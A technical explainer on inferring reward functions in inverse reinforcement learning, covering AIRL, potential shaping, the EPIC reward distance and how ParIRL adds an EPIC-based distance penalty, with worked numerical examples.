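# Penalising the distance between inferred reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

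## How rewards are inferred from demonstrations, and how the inference goes wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods for inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent can do, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Writing the function is often the hard part. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even a robot that uses a camera to insert a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function, and that most real tasks need far more complex ones. IRL is attractive for tasks such as driving and walking, which people can easily demonstrate but find hard to specify.

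Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and some of them produce bad behaviour once the situation changes. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, including a penalty on the distance between inferred reward functions.

### States, returns and regret

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. These transition probabilities are called the environment's dynamics. The agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) for the transition. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy.

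The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximises expected return.

For example, an agent at a junction can go to A, B or C, and it stays wherever it goes. Its user values each step in A at 1, each step in B at 0.8 and each step in C at 0, and γ is 0.9. Going to A then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Going to B earns 8 and going to C earns 0, so the optimal policy is to go to A. Regret is the return, measured by the true reward, that an agent loses by optimising another reward function. The regret is 2 if that function sends the agent to B and 10 if it sends the agent to C.

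### What goes in and what comes out

An IRL algorithm takes a demonstrator's trajectories and the environment, or a simulator of it, and outputs a reward function. Most recent algorithms also output a policy trained on that reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The core difficulty is that this set contains more than one function.

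Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for inferring a reward function, although copying the demonstrator's policy directly would be simpler. A reward function, they argue, describes the demonstrator's preferences compactly and remains useful when the learner's situation differs mildly, for example when it contains additional states. Transfer means using an inferred reward function to train a policy in an environment other than the one where the demonstrations were made. It is the main reason to want a reward function, and it is also where an incorrect one causes harm.

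Every IRL method assumes a behavioural model, which describes how the demonstrator's actions follow from the reward. The simplest model, that the demonstrator acts optimally, has two problems. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any demonstration. People also make mistakes, so there may be no interesting reward function under which their trajectories are exactly optimal.

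Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced strict optimality with a probability distribution over paths. They described each path by a list of feature counts f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and took its reward to be a weighted sum θ·f. The probability of a path is then

P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. Learning means choosing the weights θ that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The gradient for this has a simple form: the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the counts that the model expects. If the model turns left more often than the drivers do, the weight on left turns goes down. Learning stops when the counts match, and if the true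 reward really is a weighted sum of these features, the learner then earns the same true reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On withheld trips, its most likely routes matched the drivers' actual routes for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The withheld trips used the same road network, so these results are little evidence of how well the model would transfer to a different one.

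A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, conditions each action only on what the agent could know when it acted. Gleave and Toyer explain that when the environment is random, the original form is biased towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. The causal version assumes that the demonstrator maximises return plus an entropy bonus, which rewards randomising between actions, so poor choices can be explained as random mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum entropy principle to large populations of interacting agents.

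Under this model the all-zero reward no longer explains all behaviour, since it now predicts aimless behaviour. The reward is still ambiguous, however. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain that maximum entropy determines which policy explains the demonstrations, but not which reward function explains that policy.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

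Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), proposed by Fu and colleagues, learns a reward function by training a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the learner's. Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) added a distance penalty to AIRL's loss in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*. Their method, ParIRL, is the main one to use such a penalty. They built it to generate varied policies from two sets of demonstrations, and did not test it as a safety measure.

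AIRL sets two components against each other. A policy π produces behaviour, and a classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)]

The only learned part is the function f. The other ingredient, π(a|s), is simply the probability that the current policy gives to the action. If that probability is 0.2 and exp(f) is 0.6, then D is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The discriminator minimises the usual cross-entropy loss for a two-way classifier:

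L = −(average of log D over expert steps) − (average of log(1 − D) over policy steps)

This loss is small when D is close to 1 on the expert's steps and close to 0 on the policy's. The policy, for its part, trains on the reward

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

With the numbers above, both sides equal log 3, about 1.1. The f on the right acts as the reward function, and −log π(a|s) is the entropy bonus from maximum causal entropy IRL. The paper's background section prints the opposite sign for an older variant that works on whole trajectories, but the paper's algorithm and appendix use the form given here. In each round of training, the policy collects trajectories, the discriminator learns to separate them from the expert's, the reward is recomputed from the new discriminator, and the policy is trained to increase it.

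At the ideal end point, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can do no better than output D = 1/2 everywhere. Setting D to 1/2 in the formula gives exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This works well for imitation but poorly for transfer, because f rewards the agent for doing what the expert did in each state, whether or not doing so still leads to a useful outcome.

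The inference can go wrong because of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward function for some function Φ of the state. Over a long trajectory these additions cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. No action can change that term, so shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and it cannot be detected from optimal demonstrations. Shaping does harm when the learned reward depends only on the state and action, not the next state. If turning left used to lead to a state with high Φ, the bonus for arriving there becomes attached to the action of turning left, and it stays attached even after a wall blocks the left-hand path.

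Fu and colleagues prove that, when the true reward depends only on the state, an inferred reward that yields the right optimal policy under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. They therefore split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward function to keep, and h accounts for the shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and sufficiently connected, and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward up to a constant. Later work, such as *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still assumes that the true reward depends only on the state.

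Their experiments support the analysis in simple cases. In one, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze by going round the left side of a wall, but at test time the opening was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently; with the alternatives, the agent kept taking the old, blocked path. In another, a simulated four-legged robot had two front legs shrunk and disabled after the reward had been learned. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, against −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact robot. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so even the successful transfer achieved less than half of the attainable score. The restriction to state-only rewards also lowered performance on a standard running task where the environment did not change, with the state-only version scoring 891.9 and the unrestricted one 1839.8.

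### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

AIRL's split deals with shaping. Gleave and Toyer point out that reward functions can also differ in ways that, unlike shaping, change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never visited. Rearranging the discriminator cannot recover information about those states.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state case that fits the junction described earlier. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, then C, then B. Say it assigns 1 to A, 0.8 to C and 0 to B. In the original environment the agent goes to A, so its regret is zero and a tester watching the trained policy finds nothing wrong. If A then becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which has the next-highest learned reward, and receives a true return of 0 when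 B would have given 8. Gleave and colleagues use the case to argue against the common practice of judging a reward function by watching a policy trained on it, since that check covers only the environment where it is done.

Whether more demonstrations would have helped depends on the demonstrator. One who never errs goes to A every time, so even a million trajectories would not show how B and C compare. A demonstrator who behaves as the maximum causal entropy model assumes does make mistakes, which are informative. Under that model, with returns of 10, 8 and 0, the demonstrator goes to B about 12% of the time and to C about once in 25,000 trials, so a large enough record would expose the swapped ranking. In a record of ten trajectories, though, there is a 28% chance that all of them go to A. Inferring preferences from mistakes is also only as reliable as the assumption that people make mistakes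 in this particular way.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, state the general point as a proposition. There exist environments with a true reward function, an inferred one, an expert policy and two non-expert policies such that

- the expert policy is optimal under both reward functions;
- by the true reward, one non-expert policy is far worse than the other;
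- by the inferred reward, the two non-expert policies are equally good.

An expert's behaviour can hide important differences in reward, as a one-step example shows. From a starting state, three actions lead to states s1, s2 and s3, and the expert always chooses s1. The true reward of s2 is far below that of s3. An inferred reward of 1 for s1 and 0 for both others explains the expert's choices perfectly, but it gives a disaster the same reward as a mediocre outcome. The learned reward in the A, B, C case reverses the lower ranks, whereas this one does not distinguish between them, so an agent that cannot reach s1 might choose either s2 or s3. The result goes back to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019), which uses demonstrators of differing skill for this reason.

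The proposition shows only that such environments exist, not how common they are or how often a real algorithm would infer the bad reward function when better ones fit equally well. Still, the example is so simple that the problem is probably not rare.

Brown and colleagues also show that ranking the non-expert policies against one another can help, because the rankings provide information about the true reward that the expert's trajectories lack. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then each claim that the expert's policy beats another policy rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Together, these claims leave a region of acceptable weights, and every reward function in that region fits the expert. Ranking the non-expert policies adds more planes, which can shrink the region but never enlarge it. Under their simplifying assumptions, each randomly chosen correct comparison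 removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven would remove 99%. They concede that nobody can draw such random comparisons in practice.

An inferred reward function can be wrong for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is ambiguity, where several reward functions fit even unlimited demonstrations equally well and the algorithm may choose a harmful one. Another is overfitting, where the reward function reflects accidents of the few trajectories demonstrated. A third is a wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour, which leads the algorithm to draw wrong conclusions from the demonstrations, for instance by treating a habitual mistake as a preference.

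The proposed safeguard adds a term to the IRL loss that controls the distance between the new reward function and one or more inferred earlier. The term uses a distance such as EPIC, which ranges from 0 to 1 and comes with an upper bound on regret. But the earlier reward functions were also inferred from demonstrations, so it is unclear what closeness to one of them can guarantee.

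## How the distance between two reward functions is measured

The mean squared error between two reward functions, which is their squared difference averaged over every transition, is an obvious measure of distance but a poor guide to behaviour. In the earlier example, an agent can go to A, B or C and stays wherever it goes. Suppose its reward depends only on the state it enters, and the true values are now 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, written (2, 1, 0), while the learned values are (2, 0, 1). The learned function swaps B and C, so it sends the agent to the worst state whenever A is out of reach. If each state counts equally, the mean squared error between the two functions is 0.67. Multiplying the true values by ten gives (20, 10, 0), which leads to the same optimal behaviour as (2, 1, 0), but the error between those two is 135, about 200 times as large.

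Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose their own family of reward distances in *STARC* and point out that a small error can be just as misleading. If the true values are (0.02, 0.01, 0) and the learned ones are (−0.02, −0.01, 0), the mean squared error is below 0.001, but an agent trained on the learned values goes to C, which has the lowest true value.

### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

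Rescaling is harmless because multiplying every reward by a positive number λ also multiplies every return by λ, so the best policy stays the best. Potential shaping is also harmless, even though it can change individual rewards a great deal. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the discounted terms that it adds for a potential Φ come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

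because each step takes back the potential that the previous step added. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term with s_T vanishes as the trajectory gets longer. Whatever the environment's dynamics are, shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the choice of the best one.

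For example, let Φ be 10 for C and 0 everywhere else, with γ at 0.9. Entering C now earns 9, more than the 2 for entering A. But each later step in C earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and these losses add up to −9 after discounting. Going to C is still worth 0 in total, and going to A is still worth 20.

The cancellation would fail if the episode ended as soon as the agent reached its destination. The agent would keep the 9, and going to C would be optimal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rules this out by requiring the potential to be 0 in every terminal state.

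Adding a constant to every reward is also a form of shaping. With γ at 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward, so an agent moving in a loop earns a bonus at each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to correct the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. From a given starting state, the discounted total of the shaping reward is still the same for every policy, so no policy gains by looping.

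Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved a converse: any other addition to the rewards changes the optimal policies for some reward function and some dynamics. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some λ > 0 and some bounded potential Φ. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment that shares their states, actions and discount factor.

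This guarantee covers only optimal policies. AIRL trains its policy with an entropy bonus of fixed weight, so the scale of the rewards affects how the policy behaves. With returns of 20, 10 and 0, the policy goes to A practically every time. Dividing all the rewards by ten gives an equivalent reward function with returns of 2, 1 and 0, but the policy then goes to C about 9% of the time.

### Building the EPIC distance

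A useful distance should be 0 between equivalent reward functions. Correlation achieves part of this. The Pearson correlation ρ measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect opposition. Multiplying either set by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves ρ unchanged. The Pearson distance converts the correlation into a number between 0 and 1:

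D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The Pearson distance between (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) is 0, as it should be. But the Pearson distance doesn't allow for shaping. If all nine moves between the three states count equally, shaping (2, 1, 0) with the potential of 10 on C gives a function 0.86 away from the original, which is further than the 0.71 between two uncorrelated functions.

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance removes the shaping before taking the correlation. Gleave and colleagues replace each reward function with a canonical version:

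Canon(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)]

In this formula, S and S′ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, U is a random action, and E is the average over all three. The formula works because shaping changes the average reward for leaving a state. Raising the potential of a state by 1 lowers the reward for every move out of it by 1, so the formula can use these averages to undo the shaping.

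The cancellation is exact. Write m for the average potential of a random state. When shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward function,

- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s);
- γE[R(s′, U, S′)] changes by γ²m − γΦ(s′);
- −E[R(s, U, S′)] changes by Φ(s) − γm;
- −γE[R(S, U, S′)] changes by γm − γ²m.

These changes add up to zero, so a reward function and its shaped version have the same canonical version. In the example, the shaped reward for moving from A to C is 9. The average shaped reward is 4 for leaving A, 4 for leaving B and −6 for leaving C, so the overall average is 0.67. The canonical reward is therefore 9 + 0.9 × (−6) − 4 − 0.9 × 0.67 = −1. The unshaped function gives the same result, 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.

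The agent in the example never moves from A to C, because it stays wherever it goes. Gleave and colleagues deliberately allow such impossible transitions, because a change in the environment could make them possible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this requires evaluating a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. It proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for the dynamics.

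The EPIC distance between two reward functions is the Pearson distance between their canonical versions. When a reward depends only on the next state, its canonical version is the reward minus its average. The true values (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1), and the learned values (2, 0, 1) become (1, −1, 0). The products of corresponding entries average 1/3 and the squares of each set average 2/3, so the correlation is 0.5 and the distance is √((1 − 0.5) / 2) = 0.5. The table compares three reward functions with (2, 1, 0), counting all moves equally.

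| Reward function | Mean squared error | Pearson distance without canonicalising | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1), with B and C swapped | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (20, 10, 0), rescaled | 135 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0), shaped with a potential of 10 on C | 40.3 | 0.86 | 0 |

EPIC is a pseudometric, which means that the distance from any function to itself is 0, the distance between two functions is the same in both directions, and going from one function to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. A metric also requires the distance between different functions to be above 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) argues that dropping this requirement suits reward functions, which can have different values and still be equivalent.

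Gleave and colleagues suggest a practical use for the triangle inequality, the rule about indirect routes. When a true reward function takes a lot of resources to query, one can build a proxy for it and compare learned functions with the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.1 of the true function and a learned function is within 0.2 of the proxy, the learned function is within 0.3 of the true function. The same reasoning would apply to a reference reward in a distance penalty only if somebody knew how far the reference was from the true function.

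Gleave and colleagues also tested two other ways of handling equivalence. Episode return correlation takes the Pearson distance between the total returns of episodes. It fails when episodes start in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to the return from each start. The nearest point in equivalence class method searches all the functions equivalent to one reward function for the one closest to the other, then normalises the result. It isn't always symmetric, and the search needs its own optimisation except in small problems. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line towards a target, they compared a sparse reward with an equivalent shaped one, so the correct distance was 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while episode return correlation gave 0.56 and the nearest-point method gave 0.58.

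### Choosing which transitions count

The coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts in the correlation. Changing it can change the distance considerably, for example between (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1).

| Weight on entering A, B and C | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

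The mistake is identical in every row, and so is the harm if A becomes unreachable. With 90% of the weight on A, the distance mostly measures whether both functions prefer A to the alternatives, which they do. With no weight on B, the distance doesn't detect the swap at all. Data from a competent demonstrator would put most of the weight on A, so a distance computed with a coverage distribution built from demonstrations is likely to understate this kind of error.

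Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that includes a broad range of plausible transitions. EPIC's upper bound on regret also requires this distribution to include the transitions that the optimal policies make.

Two further distributions, one over states and one over actions, supply the random S, S′ and U in the canonical formula. Their job is to remove shaping, and they do so exactly whatever their form. They do affect how far an error in one reward spreads, though, because each reward enters the averages used for other transitions. Gleave and colleagues show that changing the reward for a single transition, from state x to state x′ by action u, changes the correction terms by at most

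(size of the change) × (1 + γP(x)) × P(u) × P(x′)

where P is the probability under these distributions. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ at 0.9, an error of 1 in one reward shifts the correction by at most about 0.0025. If the distributions were concentrated on a few states, the shift could be much larger, which is a reason to make them broad as well.

### The distance as an angle

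A reward function for a finite environment is a list of numbers, one for each transition, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per transition. Skalse and colleagues use this picture to explain EPIC. Canonicalising removes the directions that correspond to shaping. The remaining steps are to subtract the mean under the coverage distribution and to weight each transition by the square root of its probability. The correlation between two reward functions is then the cosine of the angle θ between their arrows. Since 1 − cos θ = 2 sin²(θ/2), the EPIC distance is

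√((1 − cos θ) / 2) = sin(θ/2)

Rescaling a reward function changes the length of its arrow but not its direction, so it doesn't affect the distance. The swapped rewards under uniform coverage are 60° apart, so the distance between them is sin 30°, or 0.5. Functions that point in opposite directions have a distance of 1, and uncorrelated ones, at 90°, have a distance of 0.71. Gleave and colleagues found a distance of about 0.71 between rewards for running and for backflipping in a simulated one-legged robot, so by this measure the two tasks are unrelated. A small distance requires a very high correlation, since even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

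A common shortcut scales the canonical rewards to unit length and halves the distance between them, without subtracting the mean. Skalse and colleagues warn that this equals EPIC only when the coverage distribution matches the distributions used for canonicalising. Otherwise the canonical rewards may not average zero. For example, if the three states count equally in the canonical formula but have coverage weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the shortcut gives 0.16 for the swapped rewards, about half the correct 0.33.

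EPIC can also distinguish reward functions that lead to identical behaviour in a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues designed two reward functions for a three-by-three grid, called Path and Cliff. Both have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. With equal weight on every combination of state and action, however, their EPIC distance is 0.27, or an angle of about 31°. The difference affects behaviour when the grid is slippery and moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The best policy for Cliff then follows the top row instead of the middle one, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall, which has a penalty of 4.

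At the same distance of 0.27, an agent trained on the wrong reward function therefore has zero regret on the firm grid but may lose reward on the slippery one. The distance describes the reward functions, but the amount of reward lost because of their difference depends on the environment.

### Estimating the distance and passing a gradient through it

In small environments, a computer can calculate EPIC exactly. In larger ones, Gleave and colleagues estimate it from two batches of samples. One contains N transitions from the coverage distribution. The other contains M pairs of a random state x and a random action u. For each transition in the first batch, they approximate the canonical reward as

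R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average of R(s′, u, x)) − (average of R(s, u, x))

with both averages taken over the second batch. They leave out the term −γE[R(S, U, S′)] because it is the same for every transition, and adding a constant never changes a correlation. The last step is to compute the Pearson distance between the two sets of N approximate canonical rewards.

The number of reward evaluations grows with N × M, but computing the distance doesn't require training a policy. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons on the task with the agent on a line. With 4,096 samples in each batch, the comparisons took 17 seconds in total, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. With 32,768 samples in each batch, they took just under two hours, and the widest interval was about 0.006. Training policies on the rewards took more than four hours.

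*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) notes that researchers have typically used EPIC for benchmarking and for evaluating learned rewards. Kim and colleagues instead put it in the discriminator's training objective, which requires calculating how a small change in the reward network's weights would change the distance. This is possible because every step from the weights to the distance is ordinary arithmetic. The network produces rewards for the sampled transitions, sums and averages turn them into canonical rewards, and products, a division and a square root turn those into a distance. Standard software can differentiate each step and combine the results by the chain rule. Regret would be far harder to use this way, because computing it requires training a policy on the reward function.

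The gradient is zero in any direction that only rescales or shapes the reward function, so the rest of the loss has to determine the scale and shaping. The gradient is undefined when either function gives the same canonical reward to every sampled transition, because the denominator of the correlation is then zero.

It also breaks down at a distance of exactly 0, where the slope of the square root is infinite. This can easily happen, because Kim and colleagues' algorithm starts each new reward function as a copy of an earlier one, which also serves as a reference reward. Adding a small constant under the square root would avoid the infinite slope, but the gradient would then be zero for an exact copy. Something else, such as the rest of the loss or a little random noise, would have to move the new function away first.

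Small batches can also miss rare states, but larger batches of tens of thousands of samples take a lot of computation because training needs a new estimate at every update. In the example with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, about one in seven batches of 50 transitions would include only one of the states B and C. Such a batch gives an estimated distance of 0 between (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), because both functions give A a higher reward than the other state in the batch.

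## How the distance penalty is added to inverse reinforcement learning

ParIRL uses demonstrations from two experts with different priorities to produce a range of policies between theirs. Kim and colleagues, who presented it at the 2024 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, use driving as an example. One expert cares mostly about speed and the other mostly about saving energy, but a user may want a balance that neither demonstrated.

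Each objective has its own true reward function, and a preference is a set of weights ω. Someone with preference ω has the reward function ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The aim is to find a set of Pareto-optimal policies that covers many preferences, without access to the true rewards or the experts' weights.

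ParIRL looks for reward functions that lie between the experts' and trains a policy on each. An obvious alternative is to mix the two sets of demonstrations in various proportions and run AIRL on each mixture, but Kim and colleagues found that the resulting policies drift towards a weighted mean of the experts' actions. The average of two good actions can be a bad one, as when a car steers halfway between overtaking and staying in its lane.

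ParIRL needs a distance to define "between". It has no true reward to compare with, so it measures distances from reward functions that it has inferred itself.

### The training loop

ParIRL works in steps, and each step produces two reward functions and two policies. In the first step, it runs ordinary AIRL twice, once for each expert, with no distance penalty. It then runs the two trained policies to collect new trajectories. From the second step onwards, the discriminator learns from trajectories that the previous step's policies collected, rather than directly from the original demonstrations.

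Let R₁ and R₂ be the two reward functions from the previous step. They are the reference rewards for the new step, which carries out the following procedure once for R₁ and once for R₂:

1. Copy that reference reward and its policy as the starting point.
2. Set a small target distance from that reference reward and a larger one from the other.
3. Update the new reward function R, using the discriminator loss with the distance penalty added.
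4. Update the policy to maximise R − log π(a|s), as in AIRL.
5. Collect trajectories with the updated policy, and repeat from the third instruction until training converges.

Both runs learn from the combined trajectories of the two previous policies and differ only in their starting points and target distances. One run should find a reward function a little way from R₁ towards R₂, and the other a little way from R₂ towards R₁. These become the reference rewards for the next step, so the two reward functions gradually approach each other.

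Kim and colleagues used six or eleven steps in their simulated control tasks and three in a driving simulator. With two policies per step, eleven steps give 22 policies. Later steps start from copies, so each takes, by their estimate, no more than a thirtieth of the first step's training time. Afterwards, they trained a single diffusion model on all the collected trajectories so that a user could ask for any preference, including ones between those of the 22 policies. They did not use the distance penalty in this last phase.

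### The penalty and the full loss

The distance penalty is

I(R) = (ε₁ − d(R, R₁))² + (ε₂ − d(R, R₂))²

where d is the EPIC distance and ε₁ and ε₂ are the target distances. The penalty is zero when both distances are on target. It grows with the square of any miss, whether R is too far from a reference reward or too close to it.

The discriminator then minimises

L = −(average of log D over the previous policies' steps) − (average of log(1 − D) over the new policy's steps) + β × I(R)

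The first two terms are the usual AIRL loss, with the previous policies in place of the expert. Kim and colleagues write the formula with the opposite signs and maximise it. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and Kim and colleagues used β = 9 in every task.

Comparing the penalty with the other loss terms shows how strong it is. When the discriminator can't distinguish the two kinds of trajectory, it outputs D = 1/2 everywhere and the AIRL terms add up to 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Missing one target by 0.1 adds 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the loss, while missing it by 0.3 adds 0.81. The new reward function can therefore settle slightly off target if that improves the discriminator, but a large miss increases the loss considerably.

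The penalty appears only in the reward update. The policy update is the same as in AIRL, so the penalty affects the policy only through R.

ParIRL estimates the distance from two small batches. One contains 128 transitions, with equal numbers from each policy's trajectories. The other contains 512 states and actions, drawn uniformly at random and used to remove shaping. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples in each batch for their main results. ParIRL's estimate combines about 65,000 pairs of samples, compared with about a billion for theirs, so it takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training.

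Small batches make the distance estimates noisy. As a rough guide, if the canonical rewards were independent draws from a normal distribution, a batch of 128 transitions would give a typical error of about 0.03 for a distance near 0.6 and about 0.01 for a distance near 0.1. Much of this noise should average out over many updates.

The 128 transitions that form the coverage distribution come from policies that already behave much like the experts. The penalty therefore mostly controls how much the reward functions agree in the places those policies visit. Drawing the 512 states and actions uniformly doesn't change this, because they are used only to canonicalise the rewards.

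### Why the penalty uses target distances

A simpler penalty would be the sum of the two distances weighted by the desired preference, w₁d(R, R₁) + w₂d(R, R₂). Kim and colleagues tried this, but learning was often unstable when the desired preference was balanced. Target distances also gave better results in the two tasks where they compared the approaches.

The triangle inequality suggests a more basic problem with the weighted sum. It requires that, for any reward function R,

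d(R, R₁) + d(R, R₂) ≥ d(R₁, R₂)

Suppose that w₁ is at least as large as w₂. The weighted sum is then at least w₂ × d(R₁, R₂), which a copy of R₁ achieves. The penalty on its own is therefore lowest for a copy of whichever reference reward has the larger weight, even if the weights are 51% and 49%. With equal weights, copies of R₁ and R₂ tie for the lowest penalty, and under EPIC every compromise between them has a higher one. This could explain some of the instability, although Kim and colleagues do not analyse its cause. Squaring each distance before weighting it would avoid the problem, because a blend of the two reference rewards would then minimise the penalty.

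With target distances, the designer chooses how far along the way from R₁ to R₂ the new reward function should be. The triangle inequality limits the choice, because no reward function can be close to both reference rewards if they are far apart. Kim and colleagues set the sum of the targets to the lowest value that the inequality allows:

ε₁ + ε₂ = d(R₁, R₂)

They set the target for the nearer reference reward to a small constant, whose value they do not give, and the other target to the distance between the two reference rewards minus that constant. Their appendix justifies this rule by stating that the sum of the targets "cannot exceed" that distance. The distance is the minimum for the sum, not the maximum, but the rule is the same either way.

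The sum should be kept small because a reward function could meet larger targets without resembling either expert's. Suppose that R₁ rewards speed, R₂ rewards saving energy, and the two are uncorrelated, so the distance between them is 0.71. Setting both targets to 0.71 would allow a third reward function uncorrelated with both, such as one that rewards sounding the horn. Kim and colleagues also argue from EPIC's regret bound that small distances keep regret low.

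### A worked example with uncorrelated reference rewards

The example in this subsection does not come from Kim and colleagues' paper. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are uncorrelated. Their arrows are then 90° apart, and the EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0.707. If the small target is 0.100, the other target is 0.707 − 0.100 = 0.607.

No reward function meets both targets. Since EPIC is sin(θ/2), a distance of 0.100 corresponds to an angle of 11.5° and a distance of 0.607 to an angle of 74.8°. These add up to 86.2°, but R₁ and R₂ are 90° apart.

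The shortfall arises because EPIC measures a chord, the straight line between two points on a sphere. Once every arrow has the same length, the tips all lie on the surface of a sphere, and the EPIC distance is half the straight-line distance between two tips. The chord from R₁ to R₂ passes below the surface. A point along it could meet both targets, but every reward function is on the surface. Under EPIC, the distances from a new reward function to R₁ and R₂ therefore add up to more than the minimum, which is the distance between R₁ and R₂, unless the new reward function is equivalent to one of them.

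The table compares some candidates on the shortest arc between the reference rewards, because leaving the arc would only add distance.

| Candidate reward function | Distance from R₁ | Distance from R₂ | Sum | Penalty I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of R₁ | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.0200 |
| Exactly on the first target | 0.100 | 0.633 | 0.733 | 0.0007 |
| Best compromise | 0.113 | 0.623 | 0.736 | 0.0004 |
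| Exactly on the second target | 0.133 | 0.607 | 0.740 | 0.0011 |
| Halfway between R₁ and R₂ | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.765 | 0.1303 |

The best compromise overshoots both targets, by 0.013 and 0.016. With β = 9, the remaining penalty adds only about 0.004 to the loss. The overshoot is also smaller than the likely error in a single estimate of the larger distance, so the impossible targets probably do little harm. However, the penalty can never fall to zero, even with perfect estimates and unlimited training.

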